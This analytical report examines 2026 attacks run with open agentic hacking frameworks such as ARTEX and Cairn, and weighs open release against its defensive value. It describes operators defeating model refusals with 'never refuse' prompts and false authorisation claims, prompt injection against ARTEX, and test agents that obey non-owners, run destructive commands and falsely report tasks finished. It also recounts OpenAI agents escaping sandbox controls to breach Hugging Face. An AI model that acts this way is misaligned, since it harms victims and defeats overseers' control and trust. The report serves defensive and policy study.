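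The distinction between general and specialised software is also less clear in this case, because modest changes turned a general agent into something close to an agentic offensive framework. Unit 42 found no built-in safety layer in Hermes Agent, which came with a set of instructions for getting around a model's refusals. The operator added two more instruction sets, one for finding targets and one for exploiting them.

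Similar software was more successful elsewhere. Over four days in July 2026, intruders mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, cracked 85 accounts and took 2,500 personnel records, according to the Israeli AI company Dream, cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the operator built the attack framework from Hermes Agent and OpenClaw and added software to coordinate the agents. Taiwan's digital ministry described a mixture of conventional operations and AI agents, so it is unclear how much the agents achieved by themselves.

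### BOSSAI's mixture of tools

*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, examines a lone operator in Taiwan who used 12 agents, nine of them active. Acronis worked from the attacker's own server. The server held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, his command history and data from victims, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). He aimed the agents at hundreds of organisations in at least 11 countries, and they took data from or gained access to about ten.

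The success rate depends on what counts as an attack. Reyes (2026), in *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records*, adds that the operator attacked about 15 more organisations without a confirmed break-in, and that many others had only been scanned or queued when the researchers looked. Ten successes would be 40% of the 25 organisations he attacked, but at most 5% of the hundreds he targeted. The researchers watched for only 12 days, so some of the waiting targets may have become victims later.

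Even the number of thefts is not entirely clear. The Hacker News notes that Acronis refers to stolen medical data in its summary, but in its detailed account of the Taipei patient platform says only that the records were exposed. The confirmed successful attacks required no new techniques. Reyes attributes them to default passwords, exposed services and SQL injection, a decades-old way of extracting data from a website's database.

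BOSSAI is not a clean test of the substitution argument, because the operator used open-source agentic platforms for penetration testing. He combined them with older tools and, for the attacks themselves, used locally run models whose safety training had been removed. Commercial models helped him build his infrastructure but repeatedly refused to look for or exploit weaknesses. Acronis does not say what he could have achieved without the free platforms.

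Lagonsin (2026), in *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks*, reports that the operator still had trouble supervising his agents with free software. The agents could not communicate with one another, so he often pasted one agent's report into another by hand. They produced more output than he could handle efficiently, and more than half of the high-severity and critical findings from one testing tool were false. He had also told the agents not to bother him, and one dropped a Honduran military target because it judged the target to be outside its scope.

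A better framework could have saved him many hours by passing the reports along automatically, but it could also have passed along the false findings. Which effect would have mattered more depends on how well the framework checked results and how reliable his modified models were.

Acronis's researchers are highly confident that he worked alone, but there is some doubt. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) reports that authorities have identified three suspects and detained two over ambulance data allegedly sold to funeral homes. If this is the same theft, other people may have helped with the sale or the intrusion, and the hours of human work per target would be higher than they appear.

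### Speed, skill and scale

These cases show that intruders can start without a specialised framework. They provide less evidence about how much a framework increases intruders' speed, skill or numbers. A direct test would give comparable teams the same model, budget and authorised targets, but give the framework to only half of them. The investigators instead had to rely on the records the intruders left behind.

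The reported time savings mostly compare AI with manual work. Claude's hours of activity in the GTG-1002 campaign and the rapid target analysis in the Hermes Agent case show what agents can do quickly, but not whether CyberStrikeAI would have been faster than the software those operators already had.

Much of the skill now seems to come from the model. The intruder who breached 14 companies relied on Claude for work he apparently could not do himself. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) found that AI had removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals. The report is based on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Acronis argues more cautiously that AI gives an attacker greater reach but does not necessarily make the attacks more sophisticated. On either view, someone who already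 has a capable model would gain little skill from free orchestration code.

Evidence from a larger group of misusers suggests the opposite. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk from low-risk actors. If orchestration is what most misusers lack, free software that provides it could help them substantially. But the finding may also reflect that determined and capable people are more likely to set up orchestration, in which case giving the same software to everyone else would have a smaller effect.

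A free framework would probably help misusers most by letting them handle more targets. The BOSSAI operator had hundreds of targets and too little time to read what his agents produced, a problem that good oversight software addresses. But supervising attacks on 600 targets instead of 200 does more harm only if the agents can break into some of the additional 400.

The substitution argument also works better for one release than for all of them together. GTG-1002 relied on open-source testing tools, the DeepSeek operator on an open-source agent, and the BOSSAI operator on open-source platforms, so the "something else" was partly other people's free software. If ten equally good frameworks are available, an eleventh adds almost nothing, and each of the ten developers can truthfully say the same about their own. But if all ten had kept their code private, the intruder in the cost model would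 have paid $30 per target rather than $12.50. The developer of the first framework cannot point to the other nine, and can only make the weaker claim that a coding agent would have done nearly as well.

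## Attacks run with open agent frameworks in 2026

In the second half of 2026, intruders used free penetration-testing frameworks to attack banks, ministries, software companies and human rights groups. The best-documented attacks involved ARTEX, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI. These attacks are the most direct evidence of misuse because the intruders used the released software itself.

In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that the more advanced attackers were only beginning to move from simple prompts to agents. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, says that such activity has crossed "a significant threshold". *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google has seen both state-backed groups and criminals use multi-agent frameworks to speed up intrusions.

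### ARTEX and the FBI alert

A developer in China published ARTEX in July 2026. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) explains that the operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective. One agent plans the next step, others carry it out with standard testing tools, and every result goes into a shared record of the target's systems and weaknesses. When ARTEX won a simulated-attack contest run by the Chinese technology company Baidu in September, intruders had already been using it for weeks.

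The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, lists ten sectors that attackers have targeted with ARTEX, including finance, defence and health care. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, such as administrator rights, in under three hours. The FBI also warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once.

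ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator connects one, which can be a hosted model such as Claude or GPT. DeepSeek's Flash models dominated on the attacker-controlled installations that investigators analysed. The FBI attributes this to the models' balance of capability and low cost, and to their lack of observable safeguards when the operator presents the work as a penetration test.

The FBI took much of its alert from published research, so the alert is weaker confirmation of the security companies' findings than it may seem. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, notes that the alert's count of more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet comes from the security company Censys. The three-hour figure has the same reference number as an attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise, so it may come from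 the investigation of that one attack.

### Vapor Panda's 11 days

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes how a group linked to China used ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. The security company watched one controller, the server used to direct the agents, for 11 days from 17 October. ARTEX's developer had withdrawn the code nine days before the campaign began.

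According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the controller sometimes exposed the group's tools, target files and agent transcripts. CrowdStrike recovered some of the transcripts, so it could see both what the agents tried and what reached the victims' networks. It found extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a likely one at a third, and a compromised interior ministry in the Middle East. Bot Mutiny says CrowdStrike cites no confirmation from a government or a victim.

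The group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, but The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026) reports that at least twelve others faced scans for credentials and password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. The 200 targets include a ministry that intruders explored at length and organisations that may have noticed only some failed logins.

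### South Korea, Japan and ConnectWise

Between late September and early October, an attacker used ARTEX and large language models to break into several South Korean financial institutions, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). CrowdStrike identified infrastructure linked to the campaign and concluded that data left the victims' systems, in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). According to the FBI, the attacker took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

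While analysing the attacker's infrastructure and AI coding sessions, CrowdStrike found personal details of a suspect (The Straits Times, *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China*, 2026). The company cannot confirm that this person carried out the attacks (Stanciuc, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, 2026). The coding sessions also make it harder to tell how much ARTEX helped, because an attacker with both tools might have managed some of the break-ins with the coding tool alone.

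In October, attackers also used ARTEX against Japanese companies. Greig writes that the targets included financial institutions and that the attacks caused national scandals in both countries.

The ConnectWise case shows how quickly attempted attacks can come to be reported as successful ones. ConnectWise sells software for managing other companies' computers, so a break-in there can give attackers access to its customers. Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group backed by the Chinese state. The FBI originally wrote that the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", meaning customers' separate areas on a shared cloud service. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) repeated this on 17 November. Two days later, Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced the alert with "attempted sign-ins" in place of "enabled access".

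The FBI probably corrected its text. The later wording also fits better with *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026), which reports that the group targeted hundreds of organisations and gained privileged access to some. Counting all 2,250 tenants as victims probably overstates the damage many times over.

### Stolen access to AI models

Amazon investigated a campaign in which the attackers' agents sought more computing power by searching internet-exposed AI applications for keys to hosted models. A key works like a password that lets a company's software use a model and charges the cost to the company's account. Greig quotes Amazon's description of a "self-sustaining operation", in which stolen keys paid for the model use needed to find more keys.

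This means the intruder no longer pays for the model. It may also protect the intruder, because the model's developer sees requests from a legitimate customer's account and could suspend the victim.

According to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*, Amazon's evidence came from decoy servers it runs to attract and record attacks. The agents inadvertently revealed their attacks to Amazon, as a subtitle in Baba Aissa's *Pirater pour survivre* (2026) puts it. Decoys are good for studying an attacker's methods, but they cannot show how many real companies lost their API keys.

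### Cairn

Cairn uses a single model to carry out an intrusion in a loop. The model reviews what it has established so far, chooses one action and runs it, and Cairn records the result as a new fact. The loop ends when the model decides it has reached the goal, when it runs out of options, or when the operator stops it.

Unit 42 counted 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the attackers gained unauthorised access or took data at ten of these organisations. Seven of the targets were in the semiconductor and advanced manufacturing supply chain, three worked in defence or defence policy, and four worked in human rights and civil society. Unit 42 believes that one operator or a small team ran all the operations, and has moderate confidence that they were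 meant to collect intelligence for China.

The attackers often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. Individual operations then ran for between 20 minutes and more than 50 hours. At an American teachers' union, Cairn logged access to more than a million members' records. At an industry standards body, the attackers overwrote a live ballot document and could log in as customers with control over votes.

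The attackers' server ran a modified fork of Cairn with added instructions for exploiting weaknesses. Cairn's original prompts already tell the model never to refuse, and the attackers added a false claim that every job was authorised. Each operation also produced a file stating that the client had approved the work. Neither DeepSeek's nor Zhipu's models refused, and a model that sees only the text its operator supplies has little chance of detecting such a lie.

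The records are imperfect evidence. A framework that stores a model's results as facts may also store its mistakes, and agents in other campaigns recorded successes that had not happened. Attackers who had access to a million records may not have taken them. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) adds that the researchers could not match every operation to a target, so the ten victims can't be counted as ten successes in 25 attempts.

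Other groups have also used Cairn. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three, whose aims include lasting access and financial theft. The article's headline refers to more than 100 hacked organisations, while its summary refers to hacking operations that "hit hundreds". It is unclear from either figure how many of the organisations the attackers broke into.

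### CyberStrikeAI at an internet provider

The intrusions in Japan showed that CyberStrikeAI could keep track of many targets, and a later attack on an internet provider's Linux servers gives a better idea of its speed. Microsoft investigated the attack, and Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) gives the timings. Within seven minutes of the first command that Microsoft recovered, the operation had inspected a server, found the means to open a database and begun to query subscribers' records. Within 13 minutes, it had placed remote-control files on three neighbouring servers. When the network blocked direct outside connections, it used one of those servers as a relay.

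The agent also corrected its own mistakes. For example, when it failed to reach a database service, it extended its waiting time from six seconds to eight and tried again. A person could do the same but would have to notice the failure, work out the cause and type a new command, perhaps hundreds of times in one intrusion.

The defenders contained the attack within a few hours. Microsoft cautions that its timings exclude any preparation before the first event it observed. The attacker may have spent days finding a way in, so the seven minutes measure only how fast the operation moved once inside.

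### Success rates

Vapor Panda had confirmed break-ins at no more than 4.5% of its targets, and the Cairn operator at no more than 53%. These rates are not a fair measure of Cairn's relative effectiveness, because some of the 200 organisations in the ARTEX campaign received only password guesses, while the Cairn operator ran dedicated operations, some of which lasted for days.

The counts of victims are probably too low. Companies can confirm a break-in only when they have records from the attacker or the victim, and CrowdStrike presumably sees the most on systems where customers have installed its software. The counts of targets are also uncertain, because an investigator who finds a list of names may not know whether the agents tried them all.

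For someone deciding whether to release a framework, the number of victims matters more than the success rate. Nine break-ins, some at foreign ministries, are serious even if 191 other attempts failed. The rate helps predict how many more victims there will be. An attacker who succeeds against 4.5% of targets can expect about nine more victims from another 200, if the new targets are equally weak and adding them takes little effort.

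### What the agents did and what people decided

According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people picked the targets and supervised the runs in the attacks behind the FBI's warnings, while the tools automated the work from reconnaissance to data theft.

*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes the ARTEX campaign, in which one human operator directed a hierarchy of agents. The agents shared what they had learned, changed course when something blocked them and deliberately avoided machines with detection software. In one intrusion, the planning alone took about 1.4 billion input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), or roughly a billion words. Much of this must have been the same material read again at each step, but the operator still cannot have followed the planning in detail.

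The Cairn operator did more than type one-line goals. For one semiconductor supplier, the task included the addresses of its remote-access servers and shared passwords for several sites, which someone must have gathered beforehand. The attackers also compared models and repeated attempts that had failed. Amazon's phrase "minimal human intervention" is therefore more accurate than calling the whole campaign autonomous, because it allows for a few human decisions with large consequences.

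These cases support the FBI's claim about scale better than its claim about expertise. The Cairn operator made intrusion attempts against 19 organisations within two weeks, which would be hard for one person or a small team to do by hand. But the best-documented users already had skills and used the frameworks to reach more targets. Vapor Panda has been active since 2021, Storm-0940 works for a state, and the Cairn operator knew enough to modify the software. The case of the intruder who breached 14 companies with Claude Code suggests that a beginner may well be able to do the same, but he did not need a specialised framework.

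### Lawful uses and attacks that would have happened anyway

Security teams use software like ARTEX to probe their own defences before attackers do, according to TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026). Investigators publish accounts of attacks, but testers who use ARTEX with permission usually keep their results confidential. Without a count of those tests, nobody can calculate what share of ARTEX's use is criminal or how many weaknesses it has helped fix.

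The number of installations does not fill this gap. ThreatRoundup reports 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels in data collected between June and late November, and notes that researchers and authorised testers run some of them. There would be about 420 hostile installations if attackers controlled 5% of the panels, and about 4,200 if they controlled half. Censys's figure of 1,600 covers only early November, so the two counts do not necessarily conflict. Neither count includes installations behind a firewall.

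Vapor Panda might have attacked some of its victims without ARTEX. The group already spied on governments and think tanks, and according to KIberblick, CrowdStrike thinks it probably used ARTEX to gain more access in less time, not to pursue a new mission. The marginal uplift would then be the difference between nine victims in 11 days and the number the group would have managed with its earlier methods. Publishing the group's earlier pace would allow a rough estimate, although its choice of targets and its staff may have changed too.

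The attacks mostly used old techniques. Unit 42 found that Cairn's operators relied on default passwords, known software flaws and badly protected cloud services, and concluded that AI had raised the volume and coverage of attacks but not their complexity. An FBI statement quoted in ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) similarly describes criminals and states running "familiar techniques at machine speed". The added harm could still be large, because many organisations with weak passwords have escaped attack since no one had time to try them, and a framework that automates the attempts removes that protection.

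People can also blame a well-known tool for incidents it didn't cause. In the week of the FBI alert, failures affected American banks, airports and users of Microsoft Outlook. ABC News reports that an FBI official saw no apparent connection between ARTEX and any of these failures.

### Stronger models arriving at the same time

The attacks increased while the models available to attackers were improving. On 27 August, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reported Unit 42's view that agentic AI had shifted the balance from defenders towards attackers. ARTEX was only weeks old then, and its best-known victims were attacked later. This suggests that ARTEX accelerated a change that was already under way.

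The Cairn operator's choices also suggest that the model matters. Thirteen operations used Zhipu's GLM 5.2, eight used DeepSeek V4 Flash and four used the stronger V4 Pro. The attackers seem to have switched to Pro when a target had held out against Flash. They kept the same framework, presumably because they thought the model was limiting them.

The operator who ran a DeepSeek model in Hermes Agent in May achieved no autonomous break-ins. The framework, models, targets and amount of human preparation all differed from those in this campaign, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of Cairn.

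A controlled test could. Suppose researchers give the same operators permission to attack 100 test systems under four conditions, with these invented numbers of successful break-ins:

| Software | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| General coding agent | 2 | 15 |
| Open framework | 4 | 25 |

Using the framework instead of the coding agent adds two break-ins with the older model and ten with the newer one. Switching the coding agent to the newer model adds 13 without the framework. The framework with the newer model therefore achieves 23 more break-ins than the coding agent with the older one, but 13 of those come from the better model alone.

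A framework might add nothing if the model is capable enough to plan and keep records well by itself. The published attacks of 2026 do not show whether a framework helps an attacker, because none of the attackers changed only the framework.

### The interests of the companies that report attacks

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) lists 13 related Palo Alto Networks products and services above its text. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), from the cloud security company Wiz, reports "explosive growth" in successful agentic attacks within weeks. Part of that growth could reflect better recognition of such attacks, since Wiz had published their typical traces only a month earlier. Wiz also worked with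 Google Threat Intelligence Group, which it calls an internal partner, so their assessments are not independent.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell AI models, so a story about a dangerous free framework is more convenient for them than one about dangerous models. This may influence which part of an attack they put in the headline, but it is no reason to think that they invented anything.

Several of the security companies' findings do not serve their commercial interests. Unit 42 concludes that ordinary patching and careful account management still work, CrowdStrike says it cannot confirm its suspect, and Microsoft states what its timings omit. Investigators have also worked from servers, transcripts and logs that attackers would have been unlikely to fake. It is well established that the attacks happened, but claims about how fast they are growing or how unusual they are deserve more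 caution.

Government agencies have less commercial interest in reporting these attacks, but they have published few numbers. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre has confirmed five attacks involving AI agents, according to ThreatRoundup. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to incidents at federal, state and local bodies and at operators of critical infrastructure. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), published on 5 December, extends the November warning about ARTEX to agentic frameworks in general and lists law enforcement as an additional target. ("Super intelligence" is the FBI's term for AI.) The announcement draws partly on the FBI's own investigations and on reports from victims, so it is better independent evidence than the November alert, but it gives no count of incidents.

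### Noise and speed

John Hultquist of Google Threat Intelligence Group has argued that such attacks are noisy and therefore easier to detect (Axios, 18 November 2026). An agent that tries hundreds of web addresses, retries each failure and creates several accounts within seconds leaves a pattern that few human users would produce. McCarthy and Ramati also call the attacks noisy and offer rules for detecting them. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, found that agents leave distinctive traces even when they use standard tools. Some ARTEX traffic contains the word "artex".

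An alert helps only if someone can act on it in time. The FBI acknowledges that ARTEX produces traffic that may trigger alerts, but warns that defenders have little time to coordinate a response before the attacker reaches the objective. At the internet provider, seven minutes passed between the first recovered command and the first queries of subscriber records. Containing the intrusion within a few hours, which is fast by most standards, would have been too late to protect those records.

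Some agentic attacks last longer. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* documents an intrusion in Amazon's cloud in which the attacker's software made 56 requests in 141 milliseconds, but the whole intrusion covered four accounts and lasted 16 days. Defenders who had recognised the first burst would have had plenty of time to limit the rest. Several of the Cairn operations also ran for many hours.

These attacks may not stay easy to notice. An operator can remove the word "artex" from open code in minutes, slow the agents down or spread their requests over many addresses. The FBI already warns that attackers may change how their software identifies itself and add reassuring words such as "authorized". Slower agents would take longer on each target, but they can work on other targets in the meantime. Researchers also mostly study the attacks that they or their customers have noticed, so attacks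 that are harder to notice may be common but missing from the reports.

Automatic defences can respond faster than people. In one ARTEX intrusion, protective software on the victim's machines blocked the agents from reaching the central servers that control user accounts. Agents elsewhere responded to such defences by listing the Windows machines that lacked them, so partial coverage may only redirect an attack. In its December announcement, the FBI advises organisations to let software revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems immediately, and to have people review these actions afterwards. Under this approach, a false alarm could lock out a hospital's staff or stop a factory. Small organisations may have neither the software nor anyone to review what it did.

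## What open release gives to monitoring and defence

Supporters of open release claim it has four benefits. Outsiders can check agents and the tools that watch them. Defenders can find and repair software flaws sooner. Small organisations get oversight tools they could not build themselves. When an attack tool is open, defenders can study it, learn to recognise its traffic and look for its weaknesses. Showing that a tool is useful does not establish any of these claims, because a closed version might have been just as useful.

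### Outside tests of OpenClaw agents

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week test of six OpenClaw agents in February 2026. The agents had their own virtual machines and storage, and access to email and the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail, for example by impersonating other people or hiding instructions in files.

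The researchers identified at least ten significant security breaches and wrote up eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the machine showed it had not, which someone reading only the agent's summaries would miss.

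In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a fictional password secret and then to delete the email that mentioned it. The researcher was not Ash's owner. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed a drastic reset of its email account, asked for confirmation twice, and then disabled its own email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. Ash did stop for approval, but it asked the researcher instead of its owner, so an approval gate also has to check who is approving.

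Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, and did not estimate how often. They gave the agents unrestricted access to the command line and did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people message an agent directly. The results describe a risky homemade system. Some real operators are probably just as careless, but the study does not show how many.

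Open code made this test easier to run because the researchers could choose the models, host the agents themselves, and inspect the files that held each agent's instructions and memory. They also published raw logs, so readers can check their account of what the agents did. A company with a closed product could have allowed a similar study, but it could also have refused it or restricted what the researchers published.

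### Checking the checks

Open evaluation software makes tests like this easier to repeat. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect runs tests on models and agents and records each step. Anthropic's Petri uses one model to probe another in simulated conversations, and a third to score the transcripts. Because both are open, a group that doubts a published result can rerun the test, change the scoring and see whether the result holds. The group can also check whether the scoring model is more lenient towards models from the same company. But developers can also read the tests and train models to do well on them.

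Reading the code can also reveal that an oversight function does not work. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) describes a review in which Café Security Research read ARTEX's code without running it. The reviewers found that ARTEX skips its approval step for every agent, and that it enforces the scope of a test only in its own records and does not check the commands that agents run. An authorised tester could enter a list of permitted targets and wrongly assume that the software would keep the agents to it.

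During an ordinary security test, someone with permission to examine one company could end up attacking another. Joensen (2026) explains in *ARTEX, go hack yourself* that a company's old internet address records may now point to a machine that belongs to someone else. In tests by Joensen's consultancy, Baldur Security, ARTEX was also quick to consider companies that resembled the target but were outside the test's scope.

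The ARTEX review is good evidence for openness, because few outsiders could have found the missing checks without the source code. But publishing the code did not ensure that anyone would review it promptly. The review appeared in late November, about four months after the developer published ARTEX and well after intruders had begun using it.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best evidence on repairing flaws comes from a two-year contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Seven finalist teams built systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. As Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *OSS-CRS*, such a system looks for an input that makes a program crash or misbehave, which proves the flaw is real. It then writes a repair, rebuilds the program, and checks that the same input no longer causes the fault and that the program still passes its usual tests.

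For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source projects. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). The average repair took 45 minutes. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 repairs, all for Java software. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists six real flaws in C programs and no repairs for them. C is common in operating systems and embedded devices, so this was a serious gap at the time.

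DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 per task. The presentation defines this as the cost of each success, which could be a proof that a flaw exists, a repair, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they repaired. That figure is probably too high for a single system, since several teams often worked on the same flaw, but $152 is too low for finding and fixing one. Neither figure includes the cost of the staff who spent two years building the systems.

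Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, so what the teams did afterwards is more informative. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers eventually reproduced 27 real issues from the contest. Some were not security problems. For example, one project's maintainers expect the program to raise errors when it reads a faulty document, so reports of such errors did not count. Some projects had also fixed issues before anyone reported them. Woeste thinks this was probably because the teams had already sent the projects their test programs, which found the same bugs again.

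DARPA then offered prizes for work on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database program SQLite. The agency paid out $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. According to Woeste's later figures, the FuzzingBrain team had found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43 and repaired 36. Team Atlanta, which won the contest, had found 25 flaws in 16 projects, and maintainers had repaired nine and confirmed eight more.

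These systems clearly help defenders. The case for releasing them openly is weaker, because the teams that built them made most of these discoveries and could have made them with private code. Theori, which came third, sells its system as a commercial service. Crediting openness with a repair would require evidence that someone outside the original team used the released code, or that the team would not have done the work without publishing the code.

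### Who could use the released systems

All seven teams published their code, but more than half a year later Chin and colleagues found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". The code had been written for cloud services that the organisers shut down after the final. ATLANTIS, the winning system, needed more than 20 virtual machines. The systems' parts were also hard to separate, so a user who wanted to combine one team's search method with another's repair method would have had to rebuild one of them.

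This verdict is a little too harsh. Chin and colleagues' own comparison shows that three teams had released standalone versions and a fourth had published a guide to running its system locally. The researchers were also presenting their own solution, a free framework called OSS-CRS, and several of them work at Georgia Tech, which helped build ATLANTIS. OSS-CRS runs the systems on ordinary machines and caps what each may spend on AI models. The researchers used it to run ATLANTIS on eight projects and found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them serious.

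Comparing all seven systems and identifying what they had in common required open code. But making the release useful to others took months of further work. The need for that work would also have slowed an intruder who wanted to use ATLANTIS to search for flaws. Defenders and intruders can both start using a tool much sooner if it is easy to install, as ARTEX apparently was.

Small organisations face further costs. Chin and colleagues note that a run without budget controls can cost more than $1,000 an hour. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, which came second in the contest, told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might unknowingly spend $50,000 to $75,000 searching its code with Claude, and he argues that the contest's open systems are much cheaper. Trail of Bits makes one of those systems, so he has some interest in the comparison, but a small company would struggle to pay such a bill.

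Free code does not remove the need for skilled staff either. Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering messages it had already answered. They needed several days to refine the instruction. Their laboratory had the expertise, but a dentist's office or a small charity probably would not have it.

None of this measures how many small organisations use free tools to oversee their own agents, and neither do counts of downloads and forks. To find out, a survey would have to ask them who reviews their agents' actions and whether anyone has stopped a harmful one. Small organisations plausibly benefit directly, but without such figures this has not been established.

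Small organisations probably benefit more through other people's work. A company that has never heard of the contest may use accounting software that contains SQLite, and a repair to SQLite protects the company once the software's maker passes on the update. Such repairs do not, however, give small organisations oversight of their own agents.

### Weaknesses and traces of ARTEX

Defenders can also run an open attack tool in a laboratory. At the end of November, two security teams separately showed that a system ARTEX was attacking could run its own code inside ARTEX. The security company NebuSec built decoy web services and pointed unmodified copies of ARTEX at them. The Hacker News reports that ARTEX ran NebuSec's code in 33 of 36 runs against the first six decoys, once within 27 seconds. A seventh decoy worked in all eight runs.

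The code ran in the container (a partly isolated section of the machine) that held the operator's passwords and keys. Joensen got a similar result with a different model. His agent at first refused to run a suspicious script, but ran it after misleading error messages made this look like routine troubleshooting.

These results have limits. NebuSec chose the decoys, so 33 out of 36 doesn't measure the share of real intruders a defender could catch. ARTEX downloaded seven of eight files containing direct malicious instructions but followed none of the instructions, and 17 attempts of another kind also failed. Joensen documented a single run. Neither team got out of the container and onto the rest of the machine.

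It is also unclear how much use the flaws would be to a victim. Breaking into an intruder's server may be a crime, and the server may belong to another victim. Intruders can also read the same reports and repair their copies. Authorised testers may benefit most immediately, because they now know that a hostile system could steal their passwords while they test it.

Decoys on a defender's own network are a safer use of the same knowledge. A decoy can be a fake password or file that no employee has any reason to touch, so any attempt to use it is a warning. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that all 59 of the company's ARTEX runs in Amazon's cloud touched a decoy, most within five minutes. Tracebit sells decoys and set up the test itself, but decoys have a clear advantage over searching network traffic for the word "artex", because an operator can easily delete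 that word, while an agent that stops looking for passwords loses one of its best ways to advance.

Other defenders look for traces specific to ARTEX. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes more than 270 commands in an hour and recognisable strings of text, and Censys can identify exposed installations by scanning the internet. But recognising ARTEX after an attack helps investigators more than victims. *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a warning from Amazon executives that attackers can move quickly and blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces.

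How much this benefit counts in favour of release depends on what intruders would have had without it. If they have ARTEX only because its developer published it, studying it undoes only some of the harm that the release caused. If they would otherwise have traded a similar tool privately, publication gave defenders a copy that they might not have obtained for months. Without that copy, defenders could still have learned something from captured servers, as investigators have in several of this year's attacks, but usually only after someone had been attacked.

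### OpenAI's closed monitoring

An incident at OpenAI helps separate the value of monitoring from the value of openly released monitoring tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, agents in an internal security test got past the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No one had told them to do this.

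OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It monitored many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI says that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened.

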